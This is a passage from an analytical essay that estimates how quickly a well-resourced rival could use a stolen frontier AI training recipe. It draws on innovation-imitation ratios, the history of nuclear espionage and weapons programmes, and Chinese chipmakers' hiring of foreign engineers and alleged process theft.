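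This simple calculation applies the 70% ratio to all ten of OpenAI's months, including the final training run, but a rival with the same chips can't finish the same run in 70% of the time. If the run took three of those months, the ratio should apply only to the other seven, and the rival would need 3 + 7 × 0.70, or 7.9 months.

That total is for a rival without the code. The last column of the table assumes that stolen files replace half of the work outside the run, which is the same guess used for Meta's catch-up and has no better evidence behind it.

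| Imitation time ÷ innovation time | Simple estimate | With a fixed three-month run | Work outside the run | Left after theft of the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 months | 5.8 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 0.70 | 7 months | 7.9 months | 4.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.00 | 10 months | 10 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The times in the last column are well below the nine-month limit taken from Amazon, and the two are comparable because both leave out the training run. The figure in the bottom row may be too low. When copying is as slow as inventing, the reason is often the innovator's know-how, and the files might then replace much less than half of the work. If they replaced none of it, the rival would need all seven months.

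The ratio also overestimates imitation time if the development time covers too much work. It gives 42 months when applied to everything a lab has learned in five years, but Meta, xAI and Amazon took nine to 12 months to pass the level the leaders had at the start. Most of what a leading lab knew five years ago is now public, so a rival has to imitate only the more recent work.

### What factories have that training runs don't

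Mansfield's imitation times include building a prototype or pilot plant, investing in equipment, and starting up manufacturing and marketing. A well-resourced AI rival already has its equivalent of the factory. It can copy the code exactly and test a small change in hours, and it doesn't need to sell the resulting model to match the leader's. These differences suggest a ratio below 0.70 for software. The two reasoning models are consistent with that, but they are among the fastest known cases in AI, so they can't show what is typical.

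Industry-wide adoption times would greatly overstate an AI rival's delay because they reflect firms' reluctance to invest. Mansfield reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to begin using important new techniques. Those firms were deciding whether an investment would pay, and many could have adopted the techniques sooner had they wanted to. A rival that had just stolen a training recipe would have little such reluctance.

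The 1981 sample also covered only products, which a competitor can buy and take apart. A training recipe is a manufacturing process, which companies guard differently. Among the chemical companies in Mansfield's 1984 paper, 72% of research projects on entirely new products were meant to reach foreign markets mainly through subsidiaries, but only 17% of those on entirely new processes were. For processes, the companies preferred to keep production at home and export the goods. They thought process technology was harder to control abroad because they would struggle to tell whether a foreign company was using it illegally. The time ratio for products may therefore be too low for a process that outsiders have never seen, although a thief who has seen the process avoids at least part of that difficulty.

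The imitators in these studies were experienced. Mansfield drew the sample from major firms in each industry, and found elsewhere that companies and countries with large research budgets tend to adopt other people's inventions quickly. Their own research helps them judge what a rival has done and adapt it. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit this description well, so 0.70 may overstate the time they need. A rival that had bought the chips but done little frontier research would probably be slower than the average imitator, even with the leader's complete repository.

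## What nuclear weapons programmes show about transferred information

In June 1945, in the best-known theft of a rival's design, a spy gave the Soviet Union a description of the American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested a copy just over four years later. That would be a very long absorption delay in AI, but a country building a bomb also has to produce *fissile material*, the specially prepared uranium or plutonium that explodes. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, which a well-resourced rival already has.

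Later programmes received very different amounts of help. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) gives approximate dates for nine successful ones, in a chapter MacKenzie wrote with Graham Spinardi and first published in 1995. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance, adds dates for Libya and for the first Israeli and Pakistani weapons.

| Programme | Information and help received | Start | First test or weapon | Years |
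|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No earlier programme to learn from | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen American design | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No known design | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet equipment and training until 1960 | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | French design, equipment and training | About 1957 | 1967 | 10 |
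| India | Possibly some Soviet help | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | Possibly some Israeli help | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |
| Pakistan | Chinese design, material and technicians | About 1974 | 1990 | 16 |
| Iraq | Equipment bought from Western companies | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 | |
| Libya | Pakistani design and equipment | Help began in 1997 | None | |

### Stolen papers and returning scientists

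The spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Another physicist, Ted Hall, also passed on the design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from atomic spying, says Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages in total from the American project.

Even with the design, the Soviet team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, according to its leader, Yuli Khariton. When he asked for 70 people to staff a design laboratory, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The scientists knew so little about production that in 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run that side of the work.

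Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which would mean they saved two or three years. Michael Gordin thinks it is an open question whether they saved any time, because the team checked the stolen data so laboriously. The team had to consider that the Americans might have planted false information, and its leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Gordin accepts that the spies greatly reduced the team's uncertainty. The essay on espionage favours Holloway's estimate because checking a design should be easier than inventing one, but it regards the figure as a subjective guess.

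By Holloway's dates, a programme that would have taken six or seven years took four, so the stolen information cut the time by between a third (2 ÷ 6) and 43% (3 ÷ 7).

Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after returning they helped write a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because spying for Moscow had given him an outstanding memory of the work. The British hoped the manual would spare them from repeating the work done at Los Alamos, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that it mostly did not. The scientists could list the bomb's components but often didn't know how to make them, because none of them had worked on every part of the American project. They also had to redo experiments because they had left the detailed results in America.

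In 1944 planners expected a British atomic research centre, covering both reactors and weapons, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, including more than 1,000 working on weapons. Britain tested its bomb that October, more than five years after starting.

Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though its team included Los Alamos veterans and the Soviet team had none. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff. Britain also had less to spend on fissile material. Those differences evidently outweighed whatever advantage the veterans gave Britain, which suggests that personal experience was not the scarcest ingredient.

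### Gifts and purchases

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a prototype bomb, then broke its promise. But it sent parts for plants to make fissile material and trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers before withdrawing its experts in 1960. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", although the designers left behind shredded papers that turned out to be readable. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

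Losing the prototype didn't stop China, perhaps because its engineers had already received general training, the more useful part of the help. A stolen design doesn't provide that training. We can't tell how many years the training saved, because nobody knows how quickly China would have progressed without it.

Pakistan's case comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. According to Kroenig, China gave Pakistan a weapon design and a significant amount of fissile material between 1981 and 1986. It also helped Pakistan build a plant to make more, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master the proven design. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official as saying that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

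Pakistan is believed to have assembled its first weapon in 1990, up to nine years after the Chinese help began. It had a far weaker industrial base than the United States or the Soviet Union, so a richer country with the same design might have been faster. The history is uncertain because the programme was secret and much of what outsiders know comes from American officials. A government may also delay assembling a weapon for political reasons, which would look like a lack of skill from outside.

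Starting in 1997, Libya bought a design and equipment from Pakistani suppliers. The supplies ended in 2002, and Libya later agreed to give up its programme without having built a weapon. Libya may have stopped too early for anyone to know whether it could have used what it bought, since China and Pakistan took longer than five years with more help.

Iraq is a better example of what money can't buy quickly. It spent billions of dollars, bought specialised equipment from several Western countries and obtained software relevant to weapons work, yet after about 15 years it had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled staff. Iraq was also set back in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium, which forced it to get fissile material by a harder route.

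### A bomb on paper

The Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might build a bomb next, seems to point the other way. In the spring of 1964 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb from public sources. A third joined the next year, and one of the original two later left. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, according to the National Security Archive (2025), but the physicists needed about three, working part-time. Afterwards, a weapons designer told them their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

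*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the experiment's report, which the government declassified decades later, as an official study that found essentially no secrets left in bomb design. Three young physicists could work out for themselves what Soviet spies had stolen twenty years earlier, in 1945. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research that hadn't existed during the war.

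But the three physicists never had to make anything. Their design took about three person-years, less than Britain's weapons staff worked in a single day in 1952. The exercise assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

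Livermore took care to keep its own know-how out of the experiment. Its committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have told them whether they were on the right track. Unlike a stolen repository, an engineer hired from a leading AI lab could give a rival such hints every day. Frank also doubted that anyone could pass on the secret of the bomb in a few pages. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

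### Skill that a country could lose

MacKenzie and Spinardi turned this idea into a general argument about tacit skill. Published knowledge is very hard to lose, but a skill that people learn from each other can die out if nobody practises it. They argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original invention, even with the old documents. They call this loss of skill the "uninvention" of the bomb.

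Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that the first bomb-makers badly underestimated the job. According to their article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By the summer of 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists hadn't expected.

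The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models needed human judgement, which came from working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Production also depended on skill. According to one account they quote, documents had never been exact enough to guarantee a faithful copy, because factory workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications.

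MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own case. Designers who were fighting a ban on nuclear tests had a reason to say that computers couldn't replace experience, although colleagues who favoured the ban agreed that judgement was important. Most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and a simple bomb may tolerate more mistakes. Some of the knowledge the physicists lacked in 1943 could already have been written down in other fields, such as metallurgy. Since then, companies have built a lot of once-manual skill into machines and software that anyone can buy.

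They also admit that the first test in each country after the United States seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the necessary skill were very hard to acquire without the original team. They still think the evidence as a whole supports an important role for tacit skill, but they decline to quantify it in months or years.

A lack of tacit skill may explain less of the repeated work than it seems to. On Gordin's account, Khariton's team redid the American calculations largely because it couldn't trust them. Teams may repeat experiments because they lack skill or because they suspect a trick, and a historian counting staff and years may not be able to separate the two causes.

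The move to hydrogen bombs suggests that earlier experience carries over to a new method. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Most countries didn't have to start again with the new weapon, which is some evidence against the idea that each new AI training method restarts the delay. But the Americans had lost time to serious doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and the followers knew that it did.

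### Whether foreign help speeds programmes up

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how foreign help changed the *hazard*, the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. A country counted as helped if a capable supplier gave it weapon designs, large amounts of fissile material, or help building plants to make that material.

Help multiplied the hazard by about eight. Much of that could be because most of the countries without help weren't trying to build a bomb. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, help multiplied the hazard by 4.4, with a wide 95% interval of about 1.1 to 17.

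Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist whose studies include "Stop Helping Me", reaches a very different conclusion. According to the Wilson Center's profile of him, *Alexander H. Montgomery*, he points out that every other country has taken longer to build a bomb than the United States did, and attributes this to the difficulty of moving nuclear ideas and equipment from one setting to another. The American record is a harsh standard, though, since hardly any other government could spend as much on a bomb as the United States did during the war.

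The dates in the table show how the evidence can support both views. Of the nine countries that succeeded, the three that Kroenig counts as helped took about 12 years on average, and the other six took about six years. Comparing only these nine makes help look harmful, because suppliers mostly helped countries that would have struggled alone. Some of those countries might never have built a bomb without help, and Kroenig's method can detect that benefit because it also includes countries that failed.

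A bigger problem for estimating the value of stolen information is that Kroenig doesn't count spying or wartime collaboration as help. He therefore lists the Soviet Union and Britain among the countries that had none, although they knew more about the American bomb than any other foreign country. All 12 recipients on his list got help with making fissile material, while only Israel, Pakistan and Libya also got a design, so the 4.4-fold increase is mostly evidence about equipment and material.

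Research on civil nuclear aid doesn't fill this gap. Matthew Fuhrmann's early studies, as Kroenig describes them, examine why countries share civil nuclear technology, not whether the recipients build weapons faster. Hymans (2023) argues that such aid can seriously hamper a weapons programme because it gives scientists more power and makes it easier for them to leave. The example is Yugoslavia, which received generous help from both sides in the Cold War. An AI company that trained its engineers on a stolen recipe could likewise lose them to a better employer.

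### Taking out the wait for material

Making fissile material took far more people than designing the bomb. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000, about 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Countries could design a bomb while they were building the plants to make its material, so a lack of design skill did not necessarily delay the programme. Suppose the material takes four years, and the design takes two years for experts and three for beginners. Both teams finish in four years. If both had the material from the first day, the beginners would finish a year later than the experts. The total length of a nuclear programme can therefore greatly overstate the delay from missing skill, and comparing two programmes that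 were both waiting for material can hide that delay altogether.

In Britain, work on the design and on the supply of material seems to have finished at about the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the last year before the 1952 test as a frantic race, with serious problems in both. So a lack of skill may well have delayed Britain for some time, though not for the whole five years.

Livermore opened in September 1952 and could draw on the existing American stock of fissile material, so it didn't have to wait for any. Staff with the right clearance could also read what Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it harder for the two staffs to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and a third in 1954 was disappointing. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half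 years after it opened.

Livermore had deliberately decided not to copy Los Alamos and was trying to make a new kind of weapon, which probably helps explain why it took so long despite having money, material and all the documents. The Soviet and British teams set out to copy a bomb that worked, and both succeeded on their first test. An AI rival that tried to improve a stolen recipe before reproducing the original would be taking the same risk as Livermore.

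### What carries over to AI

An AI rival would probably need less time than the nuclear cases suggest. It can run stolen code immediately and test it on small models, whereas the Soviet team had to wait years for a full test. The rival also has less reason to fear false information, because it can check whether a program reproduces the results in the stolen logs. However, a planted fault that appeared only in very large runs could still waste months.

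*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies will matter most if AI progress depends on a few abstract ideas, which are the easiest thing to pass on, and less if it comes mainly from making existing systems larger. But the essay notes that 10,000 pages can hold detailed engineering as well as ideas, and a lab's repository could hold much more. It suggests that research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, would be harder to steal. Lacking it would hold a rival back mainly when designing its next model.

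Spies could try to bring over people who had the missing skill. The Soviet Union got less than it might have from agents it brought home, because it didn't fully trust them. A company would have similar doubts about an engineer who had just betrayed a previous employer.

Knowing that something is possible may help a lot even without a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme only after the Americans had used the bomb, and that Britain's success encouraged France. OpenAI gave its competitors the same kind of information when it released o1. A thief who takes a recipe after the model is on sale already knows that such a model is possible, so that knowledge shouldn't count towards the value of the theft.

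Holloway's estimate offers a check on the assumption, used in the calculations for Meta and for the ten-month reasoning method, that stolen files would replace half of the work outside the final training run. The Soviet figure is between a third and 43%. In the middle case for the reasoning method, a rival without the files has 4.9 months of such work, and the Soviet figure would leave 2.8 to 3.3 months of it instead of 2.5. If Gordin is right that the spies may have saved no time, the whole 4.9 months could remain. These figures are probably too high, because working code should replace more work than a description of a bomb did, and even the longest is well below the nine-month limit from Amazon.

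## What Chinese chipmaking shows about hired engineers and copied processes

Chinese chipmakers have spent more than twenty years hiring engineers from the companies they want to catch up with, and rivals and prosecutors have accused some of them of copying manufacturing processes. They are still years behind. But foreign governments have also stopped them from buying some of the machines they need, so missing skill can't explain the whole lag.

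### Why a recipe isn't enough to run a factory

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory repeatedly lays down films, prints patterns on them with light (*lithography*) and etches parts of them away. According to *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026), Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, has about 600 steps and gives the equipment and conditions for each. The *yield* is the share of finished chips that work.

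With so many steps, each one has to be nearly perfect. If a chip has the same chance *s* of surviving each of 600 steps, then

yield = s^600.

In a process with 600 steps, a 99.5% chance of success at each step gives a yield of 5%, a 99.9% chance gives 55%, and a 99.99% chance gives 94%. In practice, steps also affect each other. For example, a film that is slightly too thick may do no harm until a later step fails to etch through it. A wafer usually takes two or three months to go through the whole process, so engineers who change an early setting may wait that long to find out whether more of the finished chips work.

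The recipe gives the settings that worked on one factory's machines. Engineers elsewhere still have to make wafers and trace the failures to find out which small deviations matter on their own machines, so yields start low and rise with practice.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the largest maker of chips that other firms design, and SMIC is its main Chinese competitor. TSMC sued SMIC twice over trade secrets. SMIC settled the first case in 2005 for $175 million. It settled the second in 2009 for $200 million and a block of its own shares, after a California jury found against it.

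TSMC also sued one of its own former research directors, Liang Mong-song, who officially joined Samsung in 2011. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Liang enabled Samsung to jump straight from 28 to 14 nanometres, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Samsung overtook TSMC in 2015 by starting 14-nanometre production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Alum Ryang Myeong-sung Breaks Through US Semiconductor Regulations*.

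Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC that August, but accounts of the case differ. Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung*, writes that Liang leaked secrets including TSMC's 28-nanometre process. According to Wccftech, TSMC failed to convince the court that Liang had actively leaked anything, though the court kept him out of Samsung until 2016.

When Liang moved to SMIC in 2017, the company was still learning to make 28-nanometre chips, while TSMC planned to start 7-nanometre production the next year, according to Ameya360's *Leaker of TSMC Secrets Joins SMIC as Co-CEO*. In a rare forecast of one expert's effect, an analyst quoted there estimated that hiring Liang might cut SMIC's lag behind the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC at 14 nanometres from two years or more to as little as one.

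UMC started making 14-nanometre chips early in 2017, and SMIC followed in late 2019, nearly three years later, which was about the gap the analyst had expected without Liang. The record looks better if we count from where each company started. Samsung had a 28-nanometre process when Liang arrived, and took about four years to reach 14 nanometres. SMIC started the same step six years after Samsung but completed it in about two years, so it finished four years after Samsung.

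That comparison probably overstates Liang's effect, because by 2017 the step was much better understood, toolmakers had improved their machines for it, and SMIC may already have done some of the work. DigiTimes credits Liang with helping SMIC move quickly through five generations of development, from 28 to 7 nanometres. *Liang Mengsong*, a blog post by the vendor DiskMFR, says SMIC's 14-nanometre yield rose from 3% to over 95% in 298 days, but gives no source. If the figure is right, a company with a working factory and one of the world's best process engineers still needed about ten months of practice.

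### CXMT and the twelve pages of notes

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and no DRAM technology of its own. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's basic design to Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and CXMT later licensed many of its patents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years leading technology development at Qimonda and its parent companies.

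Wang and colleagues argue that the documents didn't show which of Qimonda's design choices to keep, or how to get a memory cell that worked in the laboratory into mass production, and that Kuesters could tell CXMT's engineers both. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, and it doesn't measure how much time Kuesters saved. But Qimonda's design was for 46-nanometre memory and CXMT wanted to make 18-nanometre memory, so somebody had to know how to change the design.

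Samsung started mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in February 2016, after five years of research and 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) of investment, according to Shaik (2025), in *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*. Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT planned a quicker route in August 2016. The plan, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, was to get Samsung's recipe by September 2016 and key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

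CXMT first tried to reconstruct the process from its former Samsung employees' memories. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports testimony about this from a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who worked on CXMT's equipment purchases. Jeon said the early recipe was poor. Then an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process, joined the company. Investigators say Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook before leaving Samsung. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

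If this account is right, the written recipe was at least as important as the engineers' experience. The notes covered 615 steps in twelve pages, or about 50 steps a page, so they must have been terse, and a team that had never made DRAM could hardly have used them. But this doesn't prove that the engineers would have failed working from memory alone. The alleged plan to get Samsung's recipe already existed in the month they started working from memory, so they had little time to succeed without it.

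Most of the other defendants dispute the account. They say they didn't know anyone had brought the recipe in illegally, and they say former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. The trial therefore depends partly on how much skilled people can rebuild without files. Jeon also has a personal stake, and denied the charges throughout the first trial before confessing on appeal. Jeon inferred the recipe's origin partly from CXMT's decision in 2018 to order 1.5 trillion won of equipment all at once. Jeon thought no company would do that without a proven recipe.

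These cases are still unresolved. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in April 2026, finding that the leaked data was a national core technology and that Jeon had conspired in the leak, according to Pakistan Today's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Jeon's appeal was still under way in September. DigiTimes reported that another former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, was first sentenced to seven years. On appeal, Kim received six years and a fine. In February 2026 Korea's Supreme Court overturned the appeal judgment and sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025, according to Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025). Park is wanted by Interpol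 and believed to be in China.

채 dates CXMT's mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM to 2023, about seven years after Park copied the notes. The alleged plan had allowed less than two years. Samsung had taken five years to develop the process, so imitation took about 1.4 times as long as innovation, double Mansfield's average ratio of 0.70.

The seven years overstate how long CXMT needed to make anything useful. Dexter (2026), in *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания*, reports that CXMT was producing DDR4, an older type of memory, within a few years of its founding. If that took three years, the ratio falls to 0.6. CXMT also had to build and equip a factory, which Samsung already had.

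Prosecutors say CXMT paid three members of a later development team three to five times their Samsung salaries for four to six years, which suggests it expected to need them for that long. Such spending would be strange if the copied process had been enough, unless CXMT mainly wanted their help with the next generation of memory.

### Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers

Another Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, tried to enter the DRAM business at about the same time, with help from UMC. According to Son and colleagues, an employee of the American memory maker Micron downloaded about 900 confidential documents before moving to UMC, which tried to use the information to develop DRAM with Jinhua. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged Jinhua, UMC and three individuals (US Department of Justice, *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*,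 2018).

UMC admitted to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024, a federal judge found Jinhua not guilty of economic espionage and the other criminal charges after a non-jury trial, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024). Micron had already settled its own litigation with Jinhua, according to a Micron statement in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

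Jinhua never became a serious competitor to Micron, but this isn't evidence that it failed to absorb copied documents. In late 2018 the United States started requiring a licence for any American company to supply Jinhua with goods, software or technology, and said it would refuse applications by default (the rule is quoted in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DRAM*). Jinhua lost its American suppliers before it could practise mass production. CXMT faced no such ban at the time and had years to buy machines and improve its yields. Comparing the two companies therefore shows how much equipment matters, but reveals very little about skill.

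### How much of the lag the blocked tools explain

China's lack of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can't alone explain why it made 7-nanometre chips and 18-nanometre DRAM years after the leaders, who first made both with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. EUV machines, which print finer patterns, are the most famous of the blocked tools. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to China. But they came into commercial use only in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. By then TSMC was already making 7-nanometre chips, and Samsung had been making 18-nanometre DRAM for three years.

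The United States restricted SMIC's access to tools for making chips at 10 nanometres and below in December 2020. In October 2022 it extended controls to tools for making logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres and below, and DRAM at 18 nanometres and below. Logic chips, such as processors, do calculations instead of storing data.

| Product | Leader's production | Chinese production | Lag | Controls that could have caused delay |
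|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 nm logic | TSMC, 2015 | SMIC, late 2019 | About 4 years | Few, since SMIC could buy the tools that TSMC had used |
| 7 nm logic | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2021 for simple chips and 2023 for a phone | 3 to 5 years | American tools, from December 2020 |
| 18 nm DRAM | Samsung, February 2016 | CXMT, 2023 | About 7 years | American tools, from October 2022 |

SMIC was about four years behind before the controls and three to five years behind after they started. This compares only two generations, so the controls might have added a year or two to the lag, or nothing. The 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone surprised American officials in August 2023, and Asia Times reports that many in China's chip industry praised Liang as a hero for it. The simple chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and their regular layout tolerates more faults than a phone processor's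 does.

The effect should be larger in later generations, for which the leaders do use EUV. SMIC may also have kept the lag steady at 7 nanometres by accepting low yields and high costs, which release dates don't measure.

Memory lagged more than logic, although CXMT, the memory maker, faced tight controls for only the last months of its seven years. SMIC, the logic maker, had been making chips since the early 2000s, whereas CXMT started from nothing. Teece found that transfers cost more when the recipient is far behind, which could explain this difference, but so could the time CXMT needed to build its first factory.

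A newer product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes closer to separating skill from equipment. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips that feeds data to AI processors. Making the individual chips requires many tools that fall under export controls, while stacking them faces fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues estimated that 35% of CXMT's chips for one kind of HBM worked, and that 70% of its stacks survived assembly. Overall, about a quarter of its output was good:

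0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25.

If the controls disappeared and the first yield rose to 85%, the low end of what Wang and colleagues consider normal for a mature process, the overall yield would be about 60%. If CXMT instead learned to stack perfectly but its chips got no better, the overall yield would be only 35%. So most of the loss happens in making the chips, where the export controls apply. Skill also affects that step, and 85% is optimistic for the large chips HBM uses. But a 30% loss in stacking is hard to blame on blocked equipment. Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's stacking problems partly to a lack of know-how and experience, though they note that the leading companies still struggle with taller stacks.

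### Where CXMT stands in late 2026

CXMT had 7.6% of the DRAM market in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1% in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest supplier. It earned its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. Wang and colleagues think high memory prices contributed more to that profit than better technology did. They estimate that CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5, its main new product, is still more than 30% above its competitors'.

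CXMT's HBM yields remain far behind. *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that put the company's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% for the Korean company SK Hynix. The leading companies have already moved on to the next generation, HBM4.

CXMT may be ahead in one respect, the move to a more compact memory cell layout called 4F². At the end of October it said it had finished validating prototypes, and it plans to send samples to customers by the end of the year. The new cell takes up four times F squared, where F is the width of the finest line a process can draw, while today's standard cell takes up six times F squared. Samsung has made a working test chip with the new layout but has announced no production date.

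The new layout doesn't put CXMT's memory ahead. Until recently CXMT's process drew lines about 16 nanometres wide, compared with just over 10 nanometres in the leaders' newest processes, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026). At 16 nanometres, a cell in the new layout would cover 4 × 16², or 1,024 square nanometres. At 12 nanometres, a cell in the leaders' existing layout covers 6 × 12², or 864 square nanometres. CXMT would therefore need lines narrower than 15 nanometres just to match a design its competitors already sell. It also hasn't disclosed its yield, which will determine whether it can sell the product at a profit.

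### Copying the machine that makes the chips

China has also tried to build the EUV machine it lacks. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to Reuters reporting carried in Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, who reverse-engineered ASML's machines. A source told Reuters that the prototype would have been impossible without these engineers, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

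This is the strongest claim in the chipmaking cases about the value of hired engineers, but it comes from one anonymous source. The team also had parts from ASML's machines, so it wasn't working from experience alone. According to heise online, Huawei had been trying to recruit ASML engineers on a large scale since at least 2020. If serious work began then, the prototype took about five years.

ASML needed nearly two decades to make its EUV machines commercially usable. At Mansfield's average ratio, a copy would take about 14 years, so one begun in 2020 would be finished in 2034. At a ratio of 0.40, it would take eight years. A prototype is an early milestone on either schedule, because a production machine has to print accurately all day for months. In mid-2026, Chinese chipmakers were still buying large numbers of ASML's less advanced machines, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.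 In October, CXMT still had no EUV machines for production.

### Years saved and years left

People who think hired engineers matter enormously can point to CXMT's success in DRAM. Three companies had dominated the business, and no newcomer had overcome their patents and capital, but CXMT became the fourth-largest supplier within ten years. Son and colleagues argue that in high-tech industries the movement of key people can by itself greatly shorten development. The progress of both SMIC and Samsung under Liang fits this argument.

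SMIC was about four years late at 14 nanometres even though it had hired one of TSMC's best engineers and had access to the necessary tools. CXMT had experts from Germany, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, 2.8 terabytes of documents and, if the prosecutors are right, Samsung's process recipe. It still took about seven years to mass-produce what Samsung was making in 2016, and it lost money for most of a decade.

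These arguments are compatible, because recruits can save a company five years and still leave it five years behind. How much time they save depends on how long the company would have taken without them, which nobody knows for either SMIC or CXMT. There is much better evidence that a few experts are not enough. Liang could bring judgement about which experiments to try, but SMIC's thousands of technicians and engineers still had to learn to run the process. AI labs have far fewer people working on a training run, so a few hires should make more difference there, as Meta's nine-month recovery suggests.

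### What carries over to a training run

Training a frontier model resembles running a chip factory. Both are too expensive to practise freely at full size. In both, faults can go unnoticed for a long time, and some appear only at scale. A rival whose chips differ from the leader's also has to adapt the leader's recipe before using it, as a factory with different machines would.

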